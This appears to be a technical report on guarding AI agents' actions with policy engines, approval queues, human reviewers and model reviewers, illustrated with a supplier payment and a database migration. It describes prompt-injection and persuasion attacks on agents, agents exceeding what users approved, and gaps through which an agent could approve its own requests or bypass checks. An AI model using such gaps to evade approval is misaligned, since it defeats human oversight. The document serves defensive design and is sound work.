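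*Agenra* therefore includes a checker that compares the old and new permissions and certifies a change if every sequence of calls that used to work still works. On 51 changes written by its researchers, it certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. Certification doesn't show that the new permissions are safe. For example, raising the number of emails an agent may send from one to two preserves every old sequence but also allows a second email.

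The Lean proofs cover this bookkeeping, including that no counter exceeds its quota. They assume that the monitor handles one call at a time, which rules out simultaneous payments. In trials with live models, fixed attacks led an unguarded Qwen agent to send a confidential report in 15 of 20 runs. With Agenra, or with a simpler hand-written guard, this number fell to zero. Neither guard helped the agent complete its own task, which it did in only 5 of the 20 runs with or without a guard.

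### The Open Agent Passport test

The Open Agent Passport gives each agent a signed document that lists what it may do and within what limits. Before each tool call runs, a hook in the harness has a policy engine check the call against this document, and the call proceeds only if the engine returns "allow". If the authorization service is unavailable, the hook denies the call.

Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision on the company's servers over 1,000 decisions, excluding network time. Evaluating the rules took about 15 milliseconds, and looking up the document and signing the record took most of the rest. Running the check locally was slower, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because each check started a separate Python process. Both figures are small compared with the seconds a language model often needs to produce a tool call.

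The same paper reports on a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. At the easiest level, which had a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 percent) succeeded. The model made no transfer request in 202 attempts, and the policy engine stopped almost none of the rest. At the hardest level, which had a restrictive policy and a $5,000 prize, none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

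The contrast is less informative than it looks. Uchibeke describes the hardest level as having "zero capabilities, $0 limit", so even a legitimate transfer would have failed its policy. (Elsewhere the paper says this level permits transfers to listed recipients within limits, which conflicts with this.) If the policy really allowed nothing, the result shows that nobody got around the hook by talking to the model, but not how well a policy that lets an accounts department do its work would separate good payments from bad ones.

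Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops and runs the system, and no independent group repeated the test. The paper calls the two groups of attackers comparable, but participants chose their own levels instead of being assigned at random. Most of them relied on persuasion, so the contest provides little evidence about technical attacks on the harness. It also didn't test requests for approval, an answer that the specification defines but the software does not yet implement.

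### Where a language model still has influence

People often describe policy engines as deterministic, meaning the same inputs and rules always give the same answer. An engine will apply a mistaken rule as consistently as a correct one, and a language model may have written the rules or supplied some of the inputs.

Amazon's service lets an administrator describe a policy in English and uses a model to translate it into Cedar. According to AWS, software then checks that the draft refers only to real tools and parameters, and an automated reasoning tool looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contradict each other. The reasoning tool can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, an administrator adds a condition to the exception in a discount rule. The exception then applies to fewer orders, so the rule permits more, and the tool reports the change as more permissive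 even though the added condition looks like a restriction. These checks catch errors of logic, but not a valid rule with the wrong limit. If the administrator said 2,000 euros and the model wrote 20,000, only someone who knows the intended limit will notice.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Sapien* and have a model write a new policy for every task. They argue that fixed rules don't suit a general assistant, because sending money is right if the user asked for a refund but theft if the user asked for an inbox summary. The model receives the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent starts work, but no emails or web pages, so text that an attacker plants there can't reach it.

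The policy describes permitted sequences of calls and can refer to earlier results. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", it can require the agent to read the list of invoices, then pay only Acme, and only an amount that appears in that list. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list on a web page, the policy starts out incomplete, and the model writes the rest after the agent fetches the page. A rule can also send a second model a yes-or-no question that ordinary code cannot answer, such as whether a summary is faithful.

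Most tests of such defences plant malicious instructions and count how often the agent follows them, so the results depend on both the policy and the model's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely and had fooled every model judge, and checked whether any sequence of permitted calls would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of mostly short office, travel and banking tasks, Sapien's policies blocked between 93.2 and 95.2 percent of 949 attacks, depending on the model. A simple list of allowed tools for each task blocked 82.7 to 86.8 percent. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, the researchers wrote 212 attacks that used the tools each task required. Sapien blocked 64.6 percent of them, and the tool lists blocked 32.4 percent.

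This is a demanding test, but it assumes that the policy writer follows its instructions. Even so, some of the policies it wrote were too loose. In one AgentDojo case, the policy restricted which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not whom it could name as the new recipient, a gap that matters for an accounts agent. With policies in place, the agents completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without them. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mainly because of the time spent writing policies. The deterministic checks took less than a millisecond per step.

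*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to draft rules before deployment instead of during each task. The model works from tool descriptions, examples of normal tasks and records of attacks. The Z3 solver then searches for any combination of inputs that satisfies the rules but violates a fixed security requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the draft. In the main experiments, people also reviewed the rules before the researchers froze them.

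When the agent runs, the engine evaluates a short record of facts about each call. Ordinary code computes some of these facts, such as whether the task includes the tool, but a model reads the surrounding text to work out others, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an untrusted email. Z3's guarantee covers only what the rules do with the record, so if the model marks a fraudster's account number as coming from the user, the engine may correctly apply a sound rule and still allow the payment.

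ActGov reduced attack success to zero on AgentDojo for all four models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and to at most 0.7 percent on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more changeable tasks. The attacks were fairly weak, succeeding only 3 to 11 percent of the time against undefended agents. These figures aren't comparable with Sapien's, because in these tests the attacker first had to fool the agent. On AgentDyn, the share of normal tasks completed by an agent based on DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 77 to 60 percent, while an agent based on Qwen showed no drop. When the researchers applied the model-drafted rules from AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the DeepSeek agent completed only 10 percent of its normal tasks, so such rules may be almost useless with a different set of tools.

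A model's mistakes do less damage if the model can only add restrictions. Sapien uses a second model to check whether an email is a faithful summary. A wrong "yes" removes that check, but the rules on the tool and the recipient still apply. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives its model judge more power. When the agent proposes a step that its permissions don't cover, the judge can add a permission if it decides the task needs the step. The deterministic monitor then checks the call again. This helps with tasks that can't be fully planned in advance, and in one AgentDojo experiment attack success still fell from 21.2 percent to zero. But a mistaken judge can grant authority the agent did not have before, so a person should decide whether to add a permission for payments above the threshold.

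Dogwood rules can also use a classifier's score for how likely it is that some text contains an attack. Comparing the score with a threshold such as 0.8 is deterministic, but an attacker may be able to fool the classifier. A company can reasonably refuse a payment or send it to a manager because of a high score, but it should not allow a payment because of a low score alone.

### Permitted actions that still do harm

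Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that authorization doesn't make an action safe. The sample rules would allow a payment of 1,900 euros to a listed supplier even if the company had already paid the invoice or the goods had never arrived.

Sapien's results show the same limit. Tiffany and colleagues attribute 84 percent of the attacks that got through on Toolathlon to questions of meaning that a deterministic rule cannot settle. One attacker goal was to change a candidate's rejection to "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. The agent is supposed to write that file, so a rule about tools, file names and recipients can't distinguish an accurate summary from a false one.

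More rules help in some cases. The company could require that the invoice number is new and that the warehouse has recorded a delivery, provided the enforcement point gets both facts from the company's own systems. Each rule blocks one kind of harm, but somebody has to think of it first, and each relies on another data source that can be wrong or out of date.

Rules can also limit a loss that they fail to prevent. With two listed suppliers and a cumulative limit of 5,000 euros per supplier, the agent can pay out at most 10,000 euros in any 30 days without a person's approval, and only to accounts that have been on record for at least two weeks. These limits hold even if an attacker controls every word the model produces, as long as the agent has no other route to the bank and cannot change the rules, the supplier records or the running total. Some of those payments may still be wrong, but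 the company knows the maximum loss in advance and can decide whether it could bear it.

The migration has no such maximum. A rule against deleting columns would block this script, which has to delete one, and a rule requiring a successful test would not stop it, because the test on made-up customers succeeded. The engine doesn't receive the production data, so it should return "require approval" for every such script, and the person who approves it will need more information than the engine had.

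## Approval queues with a separate executor

When the policy engine returns "require approval", the proposal goes into an approval queue until a person decides. The queue is a database table with a small program in front of it that controls what can happen to each proposal.

### The queue as a state machine

In a state machine, each item is in exactly one of a fixed set of states, and the program permits only certain moves between them. For the supplier payment, the moves might be these:

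| From | To | Who makes the move | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (new) | pending | agent | the fields are valid and the policy engine answered "require approval" |
| pending | approved | reviewer | the deadline for a decision has not passed |
| pending | rejected | reviewer | the reviewer gives a reason |
| pending | expired | queue program | the deadline has passed |
| approved | rejected | reviewer | the executor has not started |
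| approved | expired | queue program | the executor has not started by a second deadline |
| approved | executing | executor | the second deadline has not passed |
| executing | done | executor | the bank has confirmed the payment |
| executing | failed | executor | the bank has refused the payment |

A proposal that is rejected, expired, done or failed can't change state again. The executor can act only on approved proposals, and only a reviewer can approve one, so an agent that can only write proposals can't cause a payment without a reviewer's approval, however many it writes. This holds only if nobody can change the table except through the queue program.

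The record for the payment could look like this:

```
id            P-731
proposed_by   accounts-agent
action        pay_supplier
parameters    supplier S-1042, invoice 20917, 48,000 EUR
replaces      (empty)
state         pending
created_at    Tuesday 10:02
decide_by     Thursday 10:02
decided_by    (empty)
reason        (empty)
start_by      (empty)
result        (empty)
```

The agent supplies the action and its parameters once and can't change them afterwards. The queue program fills in `proposed_by` and `decided_by` from the callers' credentials.

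Two moves can arrive at nearly the same moment, for instance when a manager clicks "approve" just as the deadline passes. The queue program therefore makes every move conditional on the current state:

```
UPDATE proposals SET state = 'approved'
WHERE id = 'P-731' AND state = 'pending' AND decide_by > now();
```

If the proposal has already expired, this command changes nothing and the manager gets a message that she was too late.

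### The supplier payment in the queue

The accounts agent submits its proposal and receives the ID P-731 with the status "pending". This reply should make clear that no payment has been made yet. The agent can go on to other invoices and check the status of P-731 later.

The manager gets a notification and signs in to the approval page, which loads the supplier, account and amount from the company's records. When she approves, the queue program stores her identity and a time limit for starting the payment. The executor finds the approved record, moves it to "executing", makes the payment with its own credential and stores the bank's reference number. If the bank's reply is lost, the record must stay in "executing" until the executor finds out whether the money left the account.

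### Who may write an approval

The queue program needs evidence of who sent each decision. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who run agents on the company's servers, doesn't provide it. The function for approving an expense takes the approver's name from the caller, and the sample approval page always passes "admin". Another sample writes the name to an audit table that the guide describes as immutable, but the record is weak evidence of who approved because anybody could have typed in the name. A developer who copies this code has to add a sign-in and take the name from there.

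Temporal, which makes software for long-running processes, has a sample called *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* with a similar gap. A script sends the decision with a request number. The waiting process ignores a decision with the wrong number, so a late answer to an old request can't approve a new one. But the number doesn't identify the sender, and the sample prints it in its output. If the agent can read that output and run the script, it can approve its own request.

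Agno, a framework for building agents, can store approvals as database records, with a separate web address for submitting decisions. Once someone has resolved a record, the application continues the run without resending the decision. This makes it easier to separate permissions, because the company can give reviewers access to the decision address and block the agent from it.

The agent must not be able to operate the reviewer's interface. An agent that controls the reviewer's browser can click the approve button, and one that reads the reviewer's email can follow an approval link. Requiring the reviewer to touch a hardware key for each decision prevents both.

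### Pausing inside the process that holds the credential

Many frameworks offer a pause in the agent's own process, which is simpler than a queue. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval, either always or only for certain arguments. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, when a call needs approval, the SDK holds it back, pauses the run and gives the application a list of waiting calls. The application asks somebody, records the answer in the run's saved state and resumes the run.

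The payment function is part of the tool and normally executes in the process that resumes the run, so that process needs access to the bank credential. If the model can only produce tool calls, the pause stops it from making the payment without a decision, because the SDK won't run the function until there is one. The pause gives much less protection if the agent also has a tool for running shell commands in the same environment. Those commands may be able to read the bank credential or edit the saved state, where the SDK keeps the approvals.

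Ordinary programming mistakes can also remove an in-process pause. LangChain documents several such mistakes for LangGraph, its framework that divides an agent's work into steps called nodes. LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors. If a programmer has wrapped that code in a general error handler, perhaps to deal with network failures, the handler catches the exception and the pause never happens. Depending on the code that follows, the program may then make the payment without approval.

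When the approver answers, LangGraph reruns the node from its first line. Code that sends a payment before the pause would therefore send it once before anyone had approved it and again after the answer. LangGraph matches answers to a node's questions by position, so a developer who reorders the questions while a run is waiting could cause a "yes" to one action to count for another.

The same mistakes can still confuse an agent that uses a separate queue, but the agent can't send money because its process has no bank credential. For approvals in an outside system, LangChain recommends submitting the job in one node, saving its number and pausing in another. When the run resumes, the agent looks up the job's status in the outside system and pauses again if the job is still pending. The agent treats the message that resumes the run only as a sign that the operator has come back, so a false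 "approved" in it has no effect.

Cloudflare distinguishes three layers at which an agent can wait for a person. One uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

| Layer | What waits | Who adds the pause | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP elicitation | a request from a tool's server | the server's developer | minutes |
| Workflow approval | a task or tool operation in the application | the application's developer | up to months or years |
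| Code Mode approval | a call made by code that the model wrote | the agent's developer | until a configured expiry |

In elicitation, the agent's software shows the server's question to the user and sends back the answer, so the server relies on that software to report it correctly. Another version sends the user to a separate page, for example to authorize a payment, and is safer for anything with serious consequences.

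Cloudflare's Code Mode is a compromise between an in-process pause and a separate executor. The model writes a program, and Cloudflare runs it in an isolated environment that has no credentials and, by default, no direct network access. According to *How Code Mode works*, a runtime outside that environment intercepts each call to an outside service. If the call needs approval, the runtime stores the arguments and stops the program. After approval, it reruns the program from the start, supplies the stored results of finished calls, and carries out the approved call. If the program produces a different call on the rerun, the runtime ends it with an error, so the approval can't apply to a call the reviewer never saw.

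An in-process pause takes much less work to build than a queue with its own executor and is probably good enough for actions that colleagues can easily undo, such as opening a draft change. The separate executor is worth the effort for the payment and the migration.

### Waiting for days

The manager may take two days to answer, and the company's servers may restart in the meantime. With durable waiting, the request survives both because the system has stored it on disk. Temporal's sample can wait for days without using computing time, and its time limits keep running through interruptions. Agno's *Human-in-the-Loop Continuations* describes a test in which the developer shuts the server down just after it accepts a confirmation. The run still continues after the restart because its job was in a stored queue.

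Approvals held only in memory are more fragile. A design document for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, describes separate approval managers that each keep their entries in one process's memory. The rule that the first answer wins applies only within that process, and finished entries disappear after 15 seconds, so a reviewer who opens the request a minute later can't see what a colleague decided.

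Storing a whole paused run has drawbacks too. The saved state includes the application's own data, and OpenAI warns developers not to put secrets there unless they want them stored and transferred with the run. A new release of the agent may also be unable to resume a run saved by an old one. OpenAI advises storing a version number with each run and keeping two versions of the SDK installed together. A separate queue avoids most of these problems because it stores only the proposal. The company can update the agent or switch it off while P-731 waits for the manager.

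### Expiry, rejection and corrections

Proposals can go out of date while they wait. In the two days that a migration waits, customers may enter addresses in a format the script doesn't handle, or another team may change the same table. LangChain advises developers to reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, and the executor should do the same before it acts. A deadline limits how much can change in the meantime, and might be two days for the payment but only a few hours for the migration.

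Frameworks handle unanswered approval requests differently. LangGraph waits indefinitely unless the developer adds a limit. Temporal's sample cancels the action after five minutes by default. According to Gradion AI's *Approvals and permissions*, documentation for a coding agent, a request counts as rejected if it times out or the application abandons it.

Cloudflare's workflow function can take a time limit, such as seven days, and the guide's sample for handling timeouts treats an empty answer as a timeout. The guide's basic expense sample doesn't check for an empty answer, so if the function returns nothing at the deadline, the sample processes the expense without approval. With the approval queue, omitting this check from the agent's code does no harm, because the executor accepts only records in the "approved" state.

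The queue program should also compare the deadline with the clock each time it moves a request to a new state, as the SQL command above does. Cloudflare's Code Mode has a clean-up function that marks old paused runs as rejected, but the developer has to schedule it. A system that relied only on such a job would accept late approvals whenever the job failed to run.

A rejection is more useful with a reason. OpenAI's SDK lets the application send the model a message in place of the tool's result, such as "the invoice lists 40 units but the warehouse received 30". The agent can then ask the supplier for a corrected invoice instead of submitting the same payment again. A reason can also prompt a workaround, such as splitting the payment, so the cumulative limits still have to apply. Gradion AI's agent instead ends its turn after a rejection. The rejection doesn't undo anything the agent has already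 done in either case. If the agent has told the supplier to expect 48,000 euros, somebody has to correct that separately.

Suppose the manager notices that the right amount is 46,000 euros. If she changes the number and clicks "approve", the record no longer shows what the agent proposed, and the policy engine has not checked the new amount. If the *agent* could edit the record, it could change the account after the manager had approved. Editing before approval is fine for the wording of an email, and LangGraph's documentation shows how a person can edit an agent's draft before the run continues.

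A corrected proposal should therefore be a new record that references the old one in its `replaces` field and starts at "pending". LangChain similarly recommends creating a new job when a request changes in an outside approval system. The extra step takes the manager a minute or so. If she writes the corrected proposal herself, someone else should approve it. Otherwise, she could pay any supplier any amount on her own.

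### Finding sensitive calls by scanning code

In some agents, the model writes a program that may call several tools instead of making one tool call at a time, so the harness has to check whether any call in the program needs approval. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM, does this. Before the program runs, CUGA scans its text for calls to tools on an approval list. If it finds one, it pauses until a person confirms.

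Scanning the generated code is better than judging the user's request alone. *Introducing CUGA Policies* (Marreed, Adi and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary to go "to the team". If the generated code calls a bulk email tool with 50,000 addresses, the scan catches the tool's name even though the request sounded harmless.

Scanning a program's text can't reliably determine what the program will do. The program may build a tool's name while it runs, call the tool through a helper function in another file, or load more code from the network. Even a straightforward program may contain only `pay(supplier, total)`, with the supplier and total not set until it has read the invoices, so a reviewer who previews the code can't check the payment.

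More elaborate scanners have similar limits. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) presents a scanner for skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that people add to agents. The scanner can't recover code that a skill constructs at run time or fetches from the network, and it finds names computed at run time only with an optional analysis. *SkillsMetric* (2026) tested how well static analysis, which examines code without running it, detects malicious skills. Static analysis worked well on attacks that left traces in the code's structure, such as suspicious combinations of imports, but failed on normal-looking code used for the wrong purpose. A program that enters a new account number for a supplier looks the same whether the number is genuine or a fraudster's.

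Shlomov and colleagues don't measure how many sensitive calls their scan misses. They tested the policy system on two sets of business tasks, one of 27 and one of 26, and the share of tasks completed rose by 15 to 38 percentage points. Those gains are weak evidence about approvals, because all five policies that the paper lists for the larger improvement, on the set of 26, guide the model or warn it about unreliable tools, and none requires a person's approval. The evidence for the approval step is a demonstration in which it pauses before generated code can drop a database.

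The harness can instead intercept each call as the program makes it. Gradion AI's agent first asks for approval of the whole program, then intercepts its shell commands and tool calls as it runs. By then the variables have values, so the reviewer sees the actual command. The agent also splits most combined commands into parts, so a harmless first part can't hide a destructive second one. Anthropic offers developers a related mechanism, in which the model's code pauses at a tool call and the application receives the call and returns the result. The application could put that call in the approval queue.

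Interception works no matter how the program arrived at the tool's name, but only for calls that go through the intercepted functions. It may also stop a program after earlier steps have made changes. Scanning the program before it runs helps avoid such half-finished work. If both the scan and the interception miss a payment, the bank should still refuse it because the code has no credential.

### Overload, absent reviewers and silence

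Approvals are already common in commercial agents. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 production systems they examined ask for approval while the agent runs. They note that a single coding task can trigger dozens of requests.

Too many requests make reviewers less careful and cause delays that quickly get worse. Suppose agents submit 30 proposals a day and the reviewers have time for 20. The backlog grows by 10 a day, and after six days a new proposal has to wait three days for a decision. If proposals expire after three days, about a third will then expire unread. Agents that resubmit expired proposals add to the load. A cap on pending proposals per agent keeps one malfunctioning agent from filling the queue, but the company still has to add reviewers or let the policy engine decide more of the low-risk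 cases.

Users often deal with the load of approval requests by clicking "always allow", which Wang and colleagues criticize for silently widening what the agent may do. In OpenAI's SDK, an approval normally covers one call, but the application can extend it to every later call of the same tool in that run. A payment queue shouldn't offer this option, because a manager who chose it for the 48,000 euro payment would also approve the next one, whatever the amount or supplier.

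Reviewers also fall ill and go on holiday. Cloudflare's sample sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the request to a manager after 24. The escalation should only notify another person with the authority to decide, and leave the request "pending". The company needs to name these deputies beforehand, or somebody may share a password the first time a reviewer is away.

There is also pressure to let a request through if nobody answers. CUGA has a setting for this, and in one of Marreed and colleagues' examples the system automatically approves a bulk email after 300 seconds. They describe another example, for changes to a production database, as having a "5-minute auto-reject timeout", but its code sets the system to wait indefinitely. Anyone who adopts such an example should test what happens when no one responds.

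Automatic approval lets requests through unreviewed when the reviewers are overloaded or absent. An attacker who can influence when the agent submits a payment could choose a Friday evening, and the money could leave without anyone making a mistake.

A missing rule or a broken approval service can have the same effect as an unanswered request. CUGA has a master switch that silently skips every policy check. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent on that software-development platform receives no tools if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing. A tool without a rule, however, defaults to "Always Allow". The UK AI Security Institute chose the stricter default for Inspect, its software for testing AI models. Once a developer turns approval on, Inspect rejects any call that no approver handles, according to the institute's *Tool Approval*.

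People who ask for automatic approval often have a real problem, such as a supplier who charges for late payment or a release that can't go ahead without the migration. A company can handle urgent cases by paging a deputy or using an emergency procedure in which a named person decides. If the requests are so routine that nobody would mind a timer approving them, the company should write a policy rule that allows them up to a set amount.

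## How reliably human and automated reviewers catch a bad request

An approval queue stores the same record whether a manager checked the account number against the contract or clicked "approve" without reading the request. A common cause of careless approvals is approval fatigue, in which people who have to answer many similar requests stop paying attention to them.

### What a high approval rate means

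Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93 percent in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that reviewers aren't reading requests, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Suppose a company's agents send 140 requests a day and one harmful request arrives every five days, or one in 700. A perfect reviewer would reject only that one and approve 99.86 percent of requests, while a reviewer who never reads anything would approve 100 percent.

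The reviewer also learns little from experience. If she approves every request unread, 699 of every 700 decisions turn out fine, and she may not hear about the bad one for weeks. But a colleague complains the same day if she rejects a harmless request.

In Anthropic's data, users reject 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3 percent of its requests for single actions. A plan contains more to disagree with, which probably explains some of the gap. Still, the same users evidently don't approve everything the agent proposes.

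### Tests with planted requests

Researchers need to know which requests are bad to measure how many reviewers miss. For an Anthropic coding study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

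The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since the testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment with no code or money of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a manager who has to answer for a payment. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most of these prompts with an automated reviewer. The experiment is still the largest direct measurement here, and real reviewers could catch three times the testers' 13.6 percent and still miss most bad requests.

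Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied each action. For the second, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

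| Who decides | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model, which passes some actions to the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules, with prompts for "ask" | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the group with its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided on every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

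The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so most actions came back to them as prompts. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Some of these approvals contradicted what participants had said before the simulation. In 56 cases, a participant was prompted to approve an action after saying the assistant should never take it, and in 24 of them the participant approved.

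The model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them. People blocked no more of these actions when they saw them among 10 prompts than when they saw them among 18. So it isn't safe to assume that reviewers will judge well once a filter has removed most of the harmless requests.

Going beyond a request isn't always harmful. When asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm a flight, between 84 and 100 percent of participants did, and many users would welcome the call. The participants also had no real money or files at stake. Yan recruited some of the rules group later than the other participants, although the first 94 participants showed the same pattern. Yan can't explain why people with their own rules approved more prompts, and those people reported feeling as much in control as everyone else.

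In the supplier payment example, this is a reason to use a rule instead of a reviewer whenever the company already knows the answer. The sample rule forbids payments soon after a change of bank details, so a manager can't approve one in a hurry.

### What reviewers report, and how they avoid prompts

Software developers describe themselves as more careful than the planted-command experiment suggests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skim them, and 20.6 percent approve by default, though people could choose more than one answer. About a third said they had become less careful over time.

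The respondents were volunteers recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, and people tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. The answers are more useful for showing when people read requests more carefully. About 77 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said the same of unexpected requests. Time pressure reduces scrutiny, and one interviewee said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing and test the result afterwards.

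A smaller study had worse results. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) asked 16 participants how they usually handle permission prompts before testing a new consent interface. Thirteen said they use "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and only three said they read prompts carefully. These are also self-reports, and 16 people are too few to give a reliable percentage.

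Anthropic's usage data confirm that many people avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Most of those rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any code, so in practice they allow nearly everything.

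*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing a filesystem, dated between February 2024 and March 2026, and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, for example by switching on a "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information. Six reports had both problems. The reports come from people who chose to report a problem, so the figures don't measure how often approval prompts fail.

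The two problems need different remedies. In most of the 80 reports, a better prompt would probably not have helped, because the user had arranged not to be prompted. In the 31, more attention might not have helped. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. The migration script poses the same problem, so its reviewer needs to see how many addresses it will lose, ideally on a screen that trusted code builds from the action itself.

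Zhong and colleagues propose asking users for approval less often and later. Their filesystem, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user has reviewed and accepted the result. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. This works for files because the system can discard changes that nobody has accepted. The manager still has to decide on a payment before it leaves the bank, because the system can't take it back afterward.

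### Warnings that people can dismiss

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the dollar value, which created an order worth $444 billion. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, described the error in final notices published in May 2024.

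Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, then stopped $255 billion of the order. The system also showed a pop-up with 711 warning messages, which the trader could dismiss without scrolling through them. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that sells large orders in portions, and it sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

The hard blocks stopped part of the order even though the trader hadn't noticed the mistake, while the warnings relied on the trader to notice it. But Citigroup had no hard block that rejected the whole order because of its total size, so a large part of it still got through. A limit has to apply to the amount the company cares about, as with the payments split into small parts.

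The 100,000-euro ceiling in the sample payment rules is a hard block of this kind. If the agent misreads the 48,000-euro invoice as 4.8 million euros, the policy engine denies the proposal and no manager can approve it. If the agent swaps two digits and proposes 84,000 euros, the amount is within the limit and only the manager can catch the mistake.

Sign-in prompts have had a similar problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s 2017 guidelines on proving identity online accepted a method in which a code appeared on both the sign-in page and the user's phone, and the user compared the two and tapped "approve". The 2025 revision, SP 800-63B-4, no longer accepts this method, because users could tap without comparing the codes. An attacker with a stolen password could trigger prompts repeatedly until the user approved one to make them stop.

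NIST still accepts methods in which the user transfers the code from one device to the other, for instance by reading it on the phone and typing it into the sign-in page. Someone trying to get rid of prompts can't complete that step with a careless tap. If an attacker started the sign-in, the code also has to reach the attacker's page.

An approval page can use the same idea by asking the manager to type the last four digits of the supplier's account number from the signed contract. If the page displays those digits, typing them shows only that she looked at that field. The step takes time, and people who must do it 140 times a day will look for a shortcut, so it makes sense only for the few requests that could cause serious loss.

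### Models as reviewers

As of April 2026, none of the production systems that Wang and colleagues examined relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That changed in August, when Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a model reviews most actions that could do damage, and Claude Code prompts the user only in some cases.

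The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls because they might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A fast first check gives a yes-or-no answer and tends to block. If it flags the action, the model reasons about the same material before deciding. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

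The second check trades some safety for fewer interruptions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless calls, while both together blocked 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, adding the second check raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

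In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history. A reviewer for the accounts agent could make the same mistake if the manager emailed "please sort out this supplier".

How well a model reviewer performs depends heavily on what the researchers count as a bad request:

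| Test | Bad requests | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands from the study with paid testers (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 89% |
| Real cases of agents going too far (Anthropic) | 52 | 83% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 94.3% |
| Actions beyond what the user had approved earlier (Li and colleagues) | 291 | 2.1% |

The last figure comes from 50 work sessions by six developers, which Li and colleagues replayed through auto mode. They counted an action as bad if it crossed the boundary of an earlier approval, such as deleting a folder in one project after the user had approved work on another. Auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves and was not designed to track such boundaries. Their own tool caught 95.5 percent of the bad actions, but they had labelled the actions using the same definition of a boundary that the tool uses.

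Anthropic ran the reviewing model on the same dangerous commands that its testers had seen. The model blocked 937 of them, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers had blocked only six of the 116 that the model missed, so combining their decisions with the model's would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943.

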